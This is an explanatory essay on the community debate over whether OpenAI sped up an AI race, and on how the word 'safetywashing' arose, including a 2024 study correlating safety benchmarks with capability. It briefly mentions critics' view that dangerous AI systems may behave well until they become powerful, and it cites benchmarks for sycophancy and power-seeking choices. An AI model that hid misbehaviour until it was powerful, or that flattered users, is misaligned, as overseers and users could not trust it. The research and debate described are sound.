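Anthropic did not stay behind the frontier. In its brief of 11 November 2026, the research group Epoch AI ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on an index that combines many benchmarks, five points ahead of OpenAI's best model, though OpenAI roughly tied it within about a week. The Irish Times' *OpenAI investors question $852bn valuation as strategy shifts* (2026) reports that Anthropic's success had already forced OpenAI to rethink its strategy, after Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in three months. This confirms part of the racing charge, that Anthropic would become a strong new competitor and put more pressure on the other labs. It is unclear how much sooner AGI will arrive as a result, because many of the same researchers would otherwise have been building models at OpenAI. It is also unclear whether Anthropic's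 safety research and its caution over Mythos have reduced the risk by more than its competition has raised it. Under Anthropic's filing to go public, which Fortune described in October 2026, a trust whose members may not directly hold company stock has the power to elect most of the directors. On almost everything else, a single share held through a company of the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the vote. This protects Anthropic from outside shareholders who want it to move faster, but the founders could still speed up if they decided they had to.

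## The public argument over OpenAI in autumn 2021

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote on Twitter that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival", and that everything else the people involved had done in their lives was "a rounding error". That autumn, people on the EA Forum and LessWrong argued about whether he was right and whether to discuss it where OpenAI's staff could read it.

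### A lost spirit of cooperation

Yudkowsky aimed the remark at Elon Musk, in a thread about the social status of billionaires. He believed Musk had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" that existed before OpenAI's launch. In early September, in an online chat with anonymous invitees, he said that "open AI" still sounded to him like the worst possible strategy, partly because it meant demonising anyone who tried a safer one.

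The launch could have done so much damage only if the cooperation was solid enough to last without OpenAI and could have saved people.

The best evidence of cooperation is DeepMind's ethics board, which Musk hosted in August 2015, and Demis Hassabis's hope for a single shared project. But Musk had been discussing a rival to DeepMind with Sam Altman since May. These discussions support Yudkowsky's view of who ended the cooperation, though they also suggest there was little of it.

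A LessWrong commenter doubted that cooperation would have survived the next six years even without OpenAI. Another pointed out that countries barely manage to cooperate on nuclear weapons, carbon emissions and vaccines, and thought cooperating on AI would be harder because it needed so little capital. That reason is weaker now, because frontier AI costs many billions of dollars and an agreement is easier to reach when few organisations can afford to compete.

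Yudkowsky's pessimism makes it harder to say how much cooperation could have achieved. In the September chat he said that the main difficulty was technical, and that even a handful of well-coordinated projects could not align a powerful AI before somebody else built an unaligned one. His two claims are compatible if survival needed both cooperation and a breakthrough in alignment, which he called a "miracle". Laboratories would need time to use a breakthrough, and a race would take that time away. But if the chance of a breakthrough was 10%, for example, perfect cooperation could not have raised the chance of survival above 10%.

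He expected DeepMind to build AGI first and someone else to follow about a year later. If that was Anthropic, he could imagine it holding back too, but after two more years the technology would start to reach Facebook, hobbyists and intelligence agencies. He thought at least some of the top people at DeepMind and Anthropic would rather coordinate than destroy the world. He was warier of OpenAI, because many of the people who understood the problem with openness had left. He said he would reconsider if it renamed itself "ClosedAI" and fired everyone who believed in its original mission.

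Yudkowsky also objected to publishing in general. A laboratory can keep a result secret, announce it, describe the method, release the code or release the model, and he thought each further step shortened the time left before AGI. By this standard, OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 and GPT-3 achieved little, because OpenAI withheld the models after publishing papers on how they worked. He wanted DeepMind to let researchers keep discoveries secret without losing pay or promotion, a policy any laboratory could adopt.

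### "Why aren't you freaking out?"

The EA Forum post *Why aren't you freaking out about OpenAI?* extended Yudkowsky's argument to the people who had popularized AI risk. Its author reasoned that if they had helped inspire OpenAI, the resulting harm might outweigh any good they had done.

The author quoted an interview in which Alexander Berger, co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, relayed a view held by the scientist and writer Michael Nielsen. Nielsen thought one of the biggest effects of effective altruists' concern about AI had been to help create DeepMind and OpenAI, and to speed up AI overall. Berger said he had not seen the community grapple with this possibility, though he did not say that Nielsen was right or that the effect was clearly bad.

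The history supports part of Nielsen's view. Yudkowsky and Jaan Tallinn helped DeepMind get its early funding, though its founders wanted to build AGI anyway and might have raised the money elsewhere. The link to OpenAI is stronger, because Musk helped found it out of fear that Google was careless about safety.

One LessWrong commenter thought this influence had been good. Ten years earlier, the commenter had expected AGI to come from finance or from a company like Google, Microsoft or Facebook that had no interest in the danger. They credited Yudkowsky with changing that. By 2021, however, Google owned DeepMind, and Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor.

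The rest of the post was about OpenAI's behaviour at the time. Its author thought people could once have defended OpenAI by pointing to its safety researchers, but many of them had since left. The author also quoted Altman as saying that OpenAI aimed more to bring about something good than to prevent something bad. That remark is weak evidence of neglect of safety, since a company can aim for a good outcome and still take precautions. The departures are better evidence, because the people who left knew how OpenAI made decisions.

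The author then listed what a worried person might do, adding, "I'm not advocating any of this. I'm asking why you aren't."

| Possible action | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Stop giving OpenAI money | Donations had already dried up |
| Stop recommending jobs there outside safety | Careful people might be put off as well as careless ones |
| Organise Microsoft's staff against funding OpenAI or supplying its computing power | Microsoft was relying on OpenAI to catch up with Google |
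| Get other AI organisations to refuse to hire anyone still in a non-safety job there after January 2022 | Rivals would have to turn away excellent researchers |

The hiring boycott might also have backfired. Its deadline would have given people a reason to leave within a few months, but anyone who missed it would have had nowhere else to go.

The proposal about jobs was the most practical, because the careers organisation 80,000 Hours was advertising several positions at OpenAI. The LessWrong post *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* later repeated it. A commenter on the post worried that public pressure would make 80,000 Hours defensive, but also thought the community had been far too warm towards OpenAI and that it might be good for people to find out how many others agreed.

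The 2021 EA Forum post soon got a partial answer. OpenAI still had an alignment team, now run by Jan Leike. Others questioned why OpenAI got so much of the criticism. One wondered whether Google Brain, which published far more research, had any safety team. Another named two companies, Vicarious and Numenta, that were explicitly trying to build AGI and did no safety research. The post's author suspected that such companies mostly talked about AGI as a marketing gimmick. That is a fair reason to worry about them less than about OpenAI, but it does not apply to Google Brain.

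The most critical commenter said both the post and Yudkowsky's thread were probably harmful because they put the community's relations with a leading laboratory and a very rich donor at risk without clearly explaining what OpenAI had done wrong. The commenter argued that people should do more research than usual before saying something likely to offend, and could start by asking the departed researchers why they had left. The post's author took the advice, spent about an hour looking for addresses, emailed five former employees and set up an anonymous form.

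A commenter with the username irving, evidently the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, explained why few people were likely to answer. Irving, who had left OpenAI for DeepMind in 2019, wrote that people with inside experience and a negative impression felt "both constrained and conflicted" about speaking publicly. Irving's own conflict of interest was working for a competitor. The comment shows that some insiders thought badly of OpenAI, but not how many or why.

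OpenAI's contracts were still an obstacle years later. In *simeon c's Shortform*, simeon c suggested that funders reward Daniel Kokotajlo for refusing to sign a non-disclosure agreement when he left the company, a decision that had probably cost him a lot of money. A reply, evidently from Kokotajlo, said that an agreement he had signed when he joined OpenAI still limited what he could say.

### What OpenAI had changed

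On 9 October 2021 a LessWrong user posted the question *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, asking for a more detailed story of how the spirit of cooperation had broken down. One commenter answered that an "AI-arms-race-o'meter" had gone up and, when asked what that meant in practice, described three effects.

The first was a stronger expectation that AI researchers should publish their methods and even their models. If that expectation lasted, a laboratory close to AGI would be under pressure to share its work just when it most needed to be careful. The second was that OpenAI had become a second leading AGI laboratory, which made coordination harder. The third was that OpenAI had made its scaling results and the technology behind its GPT models public, which encouraged other companies to build similar systems and showed investors how to make money from them.

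The commenter conceded that more laboratories would plausibly have appeared anyway and that somebody would eventually have discovered scaling, but said that OpenAI made both happen sooner.

OpenAI had promoted the ideal of open AI but had since become much less open itself. A supporter of open-source AI complained that it now released nothing but marketing. The first commenter replied that the damage was done, because more people now believed in open AI and new groups had joined the race. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers who had set out to build an open GPT-3, fits this description well.

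The claim about scaling has the best evidence. Rivals built very large models soon after GPT-3 and apparently repeated a mistake in OpenAI's papers about how much text to train them on. The claim about two laboratories is weaker because it repeats Ben Hoffman's 2017 argument, which also depends on how many serious competitors DeepMind already had.

Another commenter had long assumed that the race was out of control and that nobody knew all the competitors, so trying to slow it down wasn't worth much thought. They also asked whether GPT-3 was really a different kind of escalation from DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2016. The person who had described the three effects agreed that an arms race might have been inevitable, in which case founding OpenAI might not have been bad. They added that if OpenAI had come first and Musk had then founded DeepMind, that would have been about as bad, or slightly worse.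 This charge is much less personal than Yudkowsky's, because the harm comes from adding a second laboratory, whichever one it is.

One commenter raised a different objection, that openness could calm a race. A laboratory that doesn't know how far ahead its rivals are has good reason to rush, but if they always publish, it knows it can catch up within weeks or months and has time to work on alignment. The commenter cited the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and Russia, which rely on each side being able to check on the other. Because trust takes years to build, the commenter argued, laboratories should start sharing well before AGI is close.

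The reply was that leading laboratories could share information privately, whereas publication gives it to everybody and brings in new competitors. OpenAI could withhold GPT-3 from the public and still trust DeepMind. The treaty example supports this reply, since inspectors check how many missiles the other side has without publishing instructions for building them.

The two sides also seem to have disagreed about how much finishing second matters. If AI improves gradually, a laboratory a few weeks behind has lost little and can relax. If the first AGI determines the outcome, a rival that close is the worst thing for safety, because the leader has almost no time to spare. The argument for openness therefore depends on there being no hard takeoff, as it did in Scott Alexander's 2015 essay.

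Someone else defended open AI by pointing out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while it had a monopoly on them. The person who had described the three effects replied that AGI is more tempting to use than a bomb, because its owner could make money and save lives with it without threatening anyone. Each additional owner therefore makes it more likely that someone will use it before it is safe. This is a good reply, because nuclear deterrence works only when everyone recognises the use of the weapon as an attack.

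### Whether to argue in public

The LessWrong question also asked whether people should publicly discuss OpenAI's effect on extinction risk at all. Lincoln Quirk, a technology entrepreneur, voted against it. Quirk thought a forum debate would have no effect on OpenAI but could start a damaging culture war.

A fuller version of this case in the thread argued that outsiders didn't know OpenAI's plans or incentives, so their proposals would probably be useless to it. Many of its staff came from the same community, and it would hurt them to learn that their friends were plotting against them, especially if the friends were misinformed. OpenAI might tell its employees to ignore the critics. Employees with doubts might leave, and those who stayed would be even less inclined to listen. Bad arguments could also make people dismiss better ones later. One-to-one conversations seemed more likely to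 change minds.

Several commenters wanted someone in the community to talk to Musk about AI risk, perhaps through the Future of Life Institute. Another feared that Yudkowsky's attack had already made Musk less willing to change his mind.

Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning, argued for speaking openly. She had once acted as if "a benevolent conspiracy" was working out which conversations would help AI politics and which would do harm. She now believed in it less, and thought people needed public discussion because no private forum connected the organisations and kept a record of what was said. She agreed that a culture war was a real danger, and thought people should respond by trying unusually hard to argue fairly.

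A member of the LessWrong team said they had considered building a private forum but had never found the time. Readers initially voted Quirk's comment down to −2. Someone who disagreed with it objected that hiding a sincere opinion would make a good conversation harder.

The most informative reply came from someone who had worked at OpenAI for more than five years and mostly agreed with Salamon. Wondering whether OpenAI was adding to the risk had made this employee "deeply uncomfortable and anxious countless times", and newer colleagues were suffering from it too, but the employee still wanted the conversation to happen in public. This is some evidence against the prediction that criticism would harden OpenAI's staff, though any staff it had hardened were unlikely to be reading LessWrong.

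Similar worries came up in the discussion of Jacob Hilton's 2022 post about OpenAI. An OpenAI employee worried that communication would break down further between alignment researchers and the laboratories that might have to use their ideas, and apologised in case an earlier comment had sounded like a threat to stop talking to critics. Criticism could damage relations with OpenAI, but silence left outsiders with little information.

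A commenter on the EA Forum post gave an example of how silence had misled people. OpenAI's launch in 2015 had alarmed the commenter, who probably kept this private. Gleb Tsipursky had written a long open letter against OpenAI, and the commenter recalled that Yudkowsky asked him not to circulate it, saying "Please don't". Six years later, the commenter could no longer find the letter, so this account relies on one person's memory.

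The commenter concluded at the time that people must be trying to fix things behind the scenes and that public hostility wouldn't help. This closely resembles the benevolent conspiracy that Salamon had once believed in. Private efforts included Hassabis's email to Musk and Open Philanthropy's seat on OpenAI's board, but there is little sign that anybody was coordinating them. People who stayed quiet to avoid disrupting a private plan may have been deferring to one that hardly existed.

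People's silence is weak evidence of what they think when they have reasons not to speak. In a hypothetical group of 100, suppose 50 people think OpenAI is harmful and nobody else comments.

| Share of worried people who speak up | Worried people who stay silent | Share of all silent people who are worried |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 17% |
| 10% | 45 | 47% |

If worried people usually speak up, a reader can reasonably assume that someone who says nothing probably isn't worried. But given Irving's comment, Nate Soares's later account of his 2015 welcome and Wei Dai's private refusal to invest in Anthropic, worried people in the existential-risk community probably often kept quiet, so a reader can infer little from silence there. That doesn't mean most people secretly opposed OpenAI. Many had no firm opinion, and others had real reasons to approve of it.

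Few people argued openly before 2021. Hoffman, who did, wrote in 2017 that he was publishing his criticism, although he expected he might change his mind, because he thought the process "should go on in public".

### Two later defences

Hilton, then a researcher at OpenAI, defended the company in 2022. Hilton believed that its leaders understood and accepted the basic case for worrying about extinction, and that its alignment research was much more than a token effort. In Hilton's opinion, the leaders and their critics disagreed largely about what would happen. The leaders expected a slower takeoff, had more hope of solving alignment through experiments on capable systems, and worried more about bad actors misusing AGI. Hilton expected them to change their minds if they saw clear enough evidence.

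Critics answered that such evidence might come too late. Many alignment researchers expect dangerous systems to behave well at first and fail only once they become powerful, so an absence of visible problems would be little reassurance. One commenter compared OpenAI's precautions to those of a school that plans to have its pupils jump off a skyscraper and promises them all hard hats. Someone else expected at least some warning signs of AI systems seeking power, but noted that alignment researchers disagreed about this. If such signs do appear in time, Hilton's defence is more plausible, though OpenAI would still have to act on them.

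A reader asked why people who accepted the risk would keep building the technology. A former OpenAI researcher explained that many people at the company thought progress elsewhere would largely determine when AGI arrived, so it mattered more who built it and how. They also worried that slow progress now would allow a sudden jump later, a concern that had come up on LessWrong in 2020.

In hindsight, this researcher thought the second argument had some force. Avoiding a sudden jump probably did more good than the extra safety research that slower progress around 2017 would have allowed. But the researcher thought faster progress had other, larger downsides, such as leaving the safety community less time to grow, and concluded that OpenAI had meaningfully sped up AI without adequately considering the downsides. Because the researcher knew OpenAI's reasons and partly agreed with them, this conclusion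 supports the racing charge better than most outsiders' criticism could.

Andrew Critch, who had worked at MIRI and helped to found several safety organisations, took a more favourable view in *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety* (2023). He gave humanity about a 20% chance of surviving the next 50 years, but he thought OpenAI had reduced the risk overall by releasing products that were useful and fallible enough for the public to see what AI was like and discuss it. He also thought OpenAI received too much criticism because it said and released so much, and that this criticism taught other companies to share less.

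Critch was much harsher about Microsoft. He wanted regulators to ban it from training large AI models, and hoped that more responsible investors would buy OpenAI back from it. One commenter replied that Microsoft could act as it did because OpenAI had chosen it as a partner, and that the results of that choice were fairly predictable.

Another respondent tried to work out what harm OpenAI's early success had done by comparing two deliberately simplified worlds. In one, AGI arrives when computing becomes cheap enough. In the other, it arrives when researchers have found the necessary ideas, including the idea of scaling up language models.

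| | AGI waits for cheaper computing | AGI waits for new ideas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and ChatGPT | Arrive sooner | Arrive sooner |
| AGI | Arrives at the same time | Arrives sooner |
| Effect of OpenAI's work | More time to study and discuss early systems | Less time to work on alignment |

The author thought the real world was closer to the second column, and guessed that without OpenAI, a system like ChatGPT would have taken another three to seven years to develop. OpenAI seemed better than about 90% of the companies that might have taken its place, but the author did not think this made up for the lost time.

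The first reply's author thought Google and others had been only about six months from releasing similar products. This estimate and the estimate of three to seven years may both be reasonable, because the first assumes that OpenAI had already shown the industry that scaling worked, while the second assumes that it never had.

The first column is also too favorable to OpenAI because it assumes that only the price of computing matters. A company can get more computing power by spending more as well as by waiting for prices to fall. If the price halves every two years, a company that spends 16 times as much can train a given model eight years sooner, and GPT-3 gave companies a reason to spend more.

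## How safetywashing got its name, and what it owes to the earlier doubts

In *Safetywashing*, a LessWrong post of 1 July, Scholl (2022) proposed the title as a word for misleadingly presenting a person or project as good for AI safety. Nine months earlier, people on the same site had argued about whether to criticise OpenAI in public. The word covers only part of what they and earlier critics had complained about. Scott Alexander, for example, attacked OpenAI's plan in 2015 without accusing its founders of dishonesty. The best-documented source of the word is "greenwashing". Critics of technology companies were also using a similar term, "ethics washing", by 2018.

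### Ethics washing

Ethics washing means using talk of ethics to look responsible or to avoid regulation. In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Wagner (2018) credits the term to Chris Marsden, who used it at a conference in Cambridge on 29 May 2018. Wagner thought companies and governments were treating ethics as an easy substitute for law.

Wagner's corporate example was DeepMind, which had received the health data of 1.6 million people without a legal basis. A member of its ethics team had repeatedly told a conference panel how ethically the company behaved, while blaming the British government for the data scandal. DeepMind was therefore an early target of this kind of complaint, although the complaint concerned patient records rather than extinction.

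Wagner also proposed minimum conditions for taking such a programme seriously. The programme should involve outsiders early, allow independent oversight, explain its decisions and justify its choice of standards. It should not replace people's legal rights, and it should state what happens when its commitments conflict with the law. An outsider can check most of these conditions without first deciding what is ethical.

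In April 2019 the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI. Metzinger, a philosopher and one of the 52 experts who had worked on them, called them a case of "ethical white-washing" in *Ethics washing made in Europe*, though he still thought them the best in the world. The accusation, as AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* explains it, is that companies join an ethical debate to postpone or prevent laws that would disrupt their business. Metzinger thought companies had built a whole "industry" of it, according to Times Higher Education's *Big tech funding AI ethics research to ‘delay and avoid’ regulation* (2019).

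People who feared extinction had their own reason to dislike the guidelines. The experts had reduced the long-term risks of AI to a footnote, in which some of them named superintelligence as a possible danger and "many others" called this unrealistic. Haggstrom (2019), a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, shared Metzinger's disappointment and agreed with the remark about white-washing. At least one writer on AI risk was using this vocabulary three years before Scholl's post. By the end of 2019 the backlash also had a name, "ethics bashing". In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) warned that technology policy circles now equated "ethics" with companies regulating themselves.

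Some people used the term "ethics washing" even when the subject was safety. VentureBeat's *The limitations of AI safety tools*, from about 2021, discusses Safety Gym, a set of tools OpenAI released in 2019 for training AI systems under "safety constraints". Mike Cook, an AI researcher, said it felt less like ethics washing than "wishful thinking". Cook pointed out that a self-driving car that must not hit anything may still drive two centimetres from other cars. "Safetywashing" would have suited this conversation better if it had been a common word in 2021.

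Writers on self-driving cars had already gone through the same process. In 2019 *Selling AI*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticized the industry's claims about saving lives as misleading, without using a special word for them. In 2020 The Next Web covered research on "autonowashing", a word for the overselling of automated driving that anyone who knew "greenwashing" could easily make up.

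### Butterflies, towels and a company that wanted every API

Scholl began with the example of a two-acre butterfly reserve that the oil company Chevron owns in southern California. According to Scholl, Chevron spends little on maintaining the reserve and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl took this claim from a book whose title suggested hostility to Chevron, and admitted that the claim might be misleading.

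Scholl wrote that greenwashing need not be harmful or even dishonest. For example, hotels put up signs that discourage guests from having their towels washed. Scholl guessed that these signs did slightly more good than harm, and was sure that some of the people who put them up sincerely cared. But hotels would probably care less if water and power were cheaper.

Scholl then predicted that more people would have a reason to make their work look helpful to alignment, because the field was attracting more resources, attention and people every year. This would explain why nobody needed the word "safetywashing" in 2015, when the field had so little money that nobody gained much by pretending to belong to it.

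The post's one example was a newly launched company, not OpenAI or Anthropic. It planned to train transformers, the type of model behind GPT-3, to use every API in the world. (An API, or application programming interface, lets one program give instructions to another.) The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". As Scholl understood the argument, the work would gather feedback about what people want, and people often want AI systems to act in the physical world. Scholl guessed that the project would make it harder to keep AGI safe, but had not talked to anyone there and might have missed something.

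The description fits Adept, which announced in April 2022 that it was training a model "to use every software tool and API". Identifying the company as Adept is an inference, and Adept wrote of a "practical path" to general intelligence, not the safest one. Tech Brew's *Adept wants to make an AI assistant that just gets you* (2022) reports that Adept had raised $65 million and that its chief executive, David Luan, had helped to ship GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI. If Scholl meant Adept, the example is connected to OpenAI through Luan, but the post does not mention this.

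The commenter jimrandomh had trouble imagining that a smart person would fall for the argument about APIs, but expected safetywashing to work on politicians and the public, and to help some capabilities researchers live with what they were doing. Another commenter, MathiasKB, worried about people who sincerely wanted to help. MathiasKB had left a well-paid job to work on AI policy as a trainee in the European Parliament, with only a strained idea of how this would lead to safe AI. Most people MathiasKB met in the field seemed to be making similar mistakes.

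Scholl's reply to MathiasKB is closer to the earlier quarrel than anything in the post. Scholl wrote that people often conclude that working on capabilities will somehow help with safety "just because an org's leadership pays lip service to safety concerns", even when the organisation spends only a small fraction of its resources on safety and is actively trying to advance the state of the art. Scholl did not name an organisation, but most readers in 2022 would have had one or two in mind.

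### Was the word older?

Around the start of 2024, the commenter jacquesthibs wrote that the term "safety-washing" was well known among the people they talked to while working on AI ethics in 2018. The commenter thought most of those conversations had been on Twitter, and perhaps on Slack. Scholl replied that searching LessWrong and Google before writing the post had not turned up much.

No one seems to have found a dated use of the word from before July 2022. The memory may still be right, since private messages and old tweets are hard to search. But "ethics washing" was spreading through the same circles in 2018, and after more than five years it would be easy to confuse the two. Even if people in AI ethics did use the word that year, there is no evidence that Scholl got it from them.

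The word "safetywashing" soon became common on LessWrong. The user habryka wrote in a review of Scholl's post that they had used it at least once every week or two over the previous year, but did not know whether they had picked it up there.

### Companies that look safer than they are

The EA Forum post *Beware safety-washing* (Vaintrob, January 2023) applied the word mainly to companies. It defined safety-washing as misleading people into thinking that a product or practice is safe, or that safety is a big priority for a company. Vaintrob had drafted the post before noticing Scholl's, which suggests that the idea was easy to arrive at.

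A company might choose whichever theory of safety suits it, or call its work "safety" when it means that its chatbot isn't hateful. It might also set up a safety team and show it off to journalists without giving it much power. Vaintrob thought this could lead people to take jobs at dangerous companies without realising it, make everyone relax too soon, and give companies less reason to pay for real precautions once the appearance of them was enough.

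One commenter on *Beware safety-washing* discussed the laboratories that earlier critics had worried about, and thought that what had happened with Google and DeepMind, and with OpenAI and Microsoft, was much worse than safety-washing. The commenter argued that effective altruists and others worried about extinction had been "far too placated" by the existence of safety teams at these companies, and should now push for a moratorium on developing AGI.

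### Benchmarks that rise with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues gave the word a narrower, measurable meaning in *Safetywashing* (2024). If bigger and more capable models automatically score better on a "safety" benchmark (a standard test for AI models), a company can train a bigger model and report the higher score as progress on safety. The score would have risen even if nobody at the company had worked on safety.

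Ren and colleagues first measured general capability to find out which benchmarks allow this. They collected the scores of 27 base models and 26 chat models on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and put the tests on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted total of the scores on which the models differ most, and called this total a model's capabilities score. Among the chat models, it accounts for about 71% of the variation in the test results, so one number summarizes a model's results fairly well.

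Next they ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and compared the two rankings, using Spearman's correlation. It is 100% if the rankings are identical, around zero if they are unrelated, and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. For *n* models, where *d* is the difference between a model's two ranks, the formula is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / *n*(*n*² − 1)

Suppose five models rank 1st, 2nd, 3rd, 4th and 5th on capability, and 2nd, 1st, 3rd, 5th and 4th on safety. Four of them differ by one place between the two rankings, so the sum of the squared differences, Σ*d*², is 4 and the correlation is 1 − 24/120, or 80%. Ren and colleagues treated anything below 40% as low. Students' scores on the mathematics sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%.

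They tested about two dozen safety measures, including a few for models that classify images. These are some of the results for chat models, with every score arranged so that higher means safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising very capable AI | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
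| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful and power-seeking choices in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

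About half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. Two ethics tests fell near opposite ends of the table. An obvious explanation is that a model can know what is right without doing it, but Ren and colleagues warned against trusting such explanations without measuring.

Whether a model's calibration appears to improve can depend on the measure used. A model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, also improves when a model gets more answers right, and among chat models its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%. The correlation was only 20.1% for a measure that isolates the error in the model's confidence. A company could therefore use the Brier score to report better "calibration" when its models had become more accurate but their confidence was no more reliable.

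Ren and colleagues also found that Google DeepMind had reported one part of a bias test, BBQ, as a safety result for its Gemma models. The test's creators had included that part only for comparison, and scores on it had a 76.8% correlation with capability.

A property can be important even if it correlates highly with capabilities. If more capable models repeat fewer medical myths, their users are better off. The argument is that safety researchers should spend their time on problems that growth in capabilities won't solve or will make worse. A higher score on one test also doesn't mean less danger overall, because the same growth that improves TruthfulQA scores gives models more of the knowledge that WMDP tests for.

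The exact figures are for 2024 models. Ren and colleagues thought some older tests of resistance to misleading inputs might have measured something separate from capability in earlier models, though the tests no longer did so by 2024. The researchers recommended checking again as training methods change.

### Sincere research inside a company

In 2025 LessWrong users argued about whether "safetywashing" applied to research from a fellowship programme at Anthropic. A defender of the programme thought it did not, whether the word meant empty publicity or misleading benchmarks, and counted at least four of six projects as really aimed at safety. The defender also thought safetywashing required intent, so "accidental safetywashing" made as little sense as accidental first-degree murder.

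Someone else replied that most greenwashing involves no conscious scheming, and that most safetywashing doesn't either. They proposed that research counts as safetywashing if the company's financial and reputational interests have substantially skewed it, so that the researchers' mistakes tend to suit the company. They compared such researchers to statisticians at a tobacco firm, most of whom probably found some way to think of their work as honest.

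A participant who knew many of the researchers was startled to learn that anyone used the word this way. The participant was confident that the researchers cared about safety, and thought it simpler to suppose that they were wrong than that money had corrupted them. If it had, the participant would have expected someone to quit and talk about it publicly. Someone replied that Anthropic had asked some people to sign non-disclosure agreements, and that silence about an organisation proves very little. The same problem had come up with OpenAI in 2021.

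One could in principle tell honest error from skewed error by checking how often the mistakes help the company. If researchers made ten mistakes at random, each as likely to hurt the company as to help it, nine or more would help it only about 1% of the time. But people would first have to agree on which results were mistakes, and in this discussion they could not even agree on which projects were safety research.

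This third meaning is less of a departure than the startled participant thought. Scholl's hotel staff who sincerely care about towels are much like a researcher who sincerely cares about safety and happens to reach conclusions the employer likes.

### What the word owes to the four charges

Safetywashing doesn't require a race. Adept, or whichever company Scholl had in mind, could mislead people about safety without having much effect on when AGI arrives. A laboratory could also be guilty of racing even if it described its work accurately.

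The diffusion charge is even further from safetywashing, because it accuses a laboratory of telling people too much. However, OpenAI's founders presented openness as a safety measure, while Ilya Sutskever defended it in a private email as useful for recruitment, and that comes closer to safetywashing than anything Alexander accused them of. The email became public only in 2024, so it can't have influenced the critics or Scholl.

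A laboratory can divert alignment researchers without misleading anyone, for example by offering them more money. The diversion Ben Hoffman described in 2017 did involve a false impression, because he expected newcomers who were worried about AI to mistake a capabilities laboratory for the centre of the field. MathiasKB's comment describes something similar from the inside. Hoffman and Ren's group would have disagreed about what counts as a diversion. Hoffman thought the real work was happening at places like MIRI. Ren and colleagues concluded that alignment theory, the tradition MIRI did most to create, is "a counterproductive paradigm" for guiding safety research on machine learning.

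Hoffman's charge about endorsement is the closest match. He thought Open Philanthropy's grant would lead people to conclude that OpenAI was good for safety. Scholl's remark about lip service describes people drawing the same conclusion from a leader's speeches. Ren and colleagues describe a third version, "safety by association", in which readers assume a paper is safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it.

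Hoffman's criticism and Scholl's term differ in who gives the false impression. Hoffman mostly blamed Open Philanthropy, which had lent its name, and the safety groups that had kept quiet. Scholl's "safetywashing" refers to people misrepresenting themselves. By that standard, an honest laboratory might gain from an undeserved endorsement by careless allies without having safetywashed anything.

The researchers who called GPT-2's delayed release a publicity stunt also came close to the idea of safetywashing, but they thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger. Scholl thought companies would exaggerate how much they were doing about the danger, though a company could do both.

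These are resemblances, and there is little evidence of actual influence. Scholl's post cites none of the earlier criticism of OpenAI, and Scholl wrote none of the posts that made it. LessWrong hosted much of that criticism, so Scholl may well have read it. Andrew Critch, who later defended OpenAI, recommended the phrase "existential safety" in a comment on Scholl's post but did not mention any laboratory.

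The benchmark study, Ren's paper, has clearer connections. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, commented on Scholl's post and supplied the idea for the paper two years later, so he knew the word. The paper's main text cites neither Scholl nor the early critics, but it cites a 2002 paper by Nick Bostrom for its central distinction between making AI safer and making it better at everything. The worry that capabilities would outrun safety, which drove the early doubts about OpenAI, therefore has a documented influence on Ren's paper, but the doubts themselves do not.

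Only one of the early critics' charges was a complaint about safetywashing before the term existed, and it is misleading to describe the others that way. Anyone who does so also takes a risk, because a laboratory accused of safetywashing can respond by showing that its safety work is real, which would not answer the charge that it is speeding up a race.

### How to check

A commenter on Vaintrob's post raised an objection that applies to every version of the word. People can measure a company's carbon emissions or look at how it treats its animals, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is very hard to show that a company is getting it wrong. The commenter feared that the word would become "a bludgeon" against anyone with a different opinion. A researcher might honestly think extinction unlikely, work on preventing discrimination by today's systems, call this AI safety,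 and be accused of safetywashing.

Vaintrob agreed that the world did not need more bludgeons, but doubted that people know as much about the right approach to climate or humane food as the objection implies. The objection has become stronger in one respect, because the more things "safety" covers, the easier it is for a company to find one it does well. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the word has widened to cover both milder harms and entirely new kinds of harm.

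In his answer on Scholl's post, Hendrycks proposed that authors who claim a paper reduces existential risk attach a questionnaire, the "X-Risk Sheet", explaining how. The sheet reminded a commenter called Bird Concept of the safety forms that psychology students fill in just before a deadline. Bird Concept had worked on AI forecasting for about two years, had stopped because it didn't seem to matter for alignment, and found the sheet attached to a new forecasting paper unconvincing. Bird Concept argued that almost any AI paper could claim to help at that level of abstraction, and that if such forms became common, researchers with nothing to say about safety would feel pressure to say something anyway.

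A member of Hendrycks's staff replied that without the form, the authors would still tell funders their paper was relevant to safety, but critics would have nothing in writing to attack. The employee wanted the form only for papers that claim to be about safety or seek safety funding. This seems right, since the form can stop authors from changing their argument to suit the audience, although it can't make a weak argument strong.

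Ren and colleagues' correlations require less judgement. A high correlation means that a score would probably have gone up anyway, and anyone with the data can repeat the calculation. But the correlations don't show whether a benchmark measures something worth having, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't prove quality. The correlations also don't measure a laboratory's effect on its rivals.

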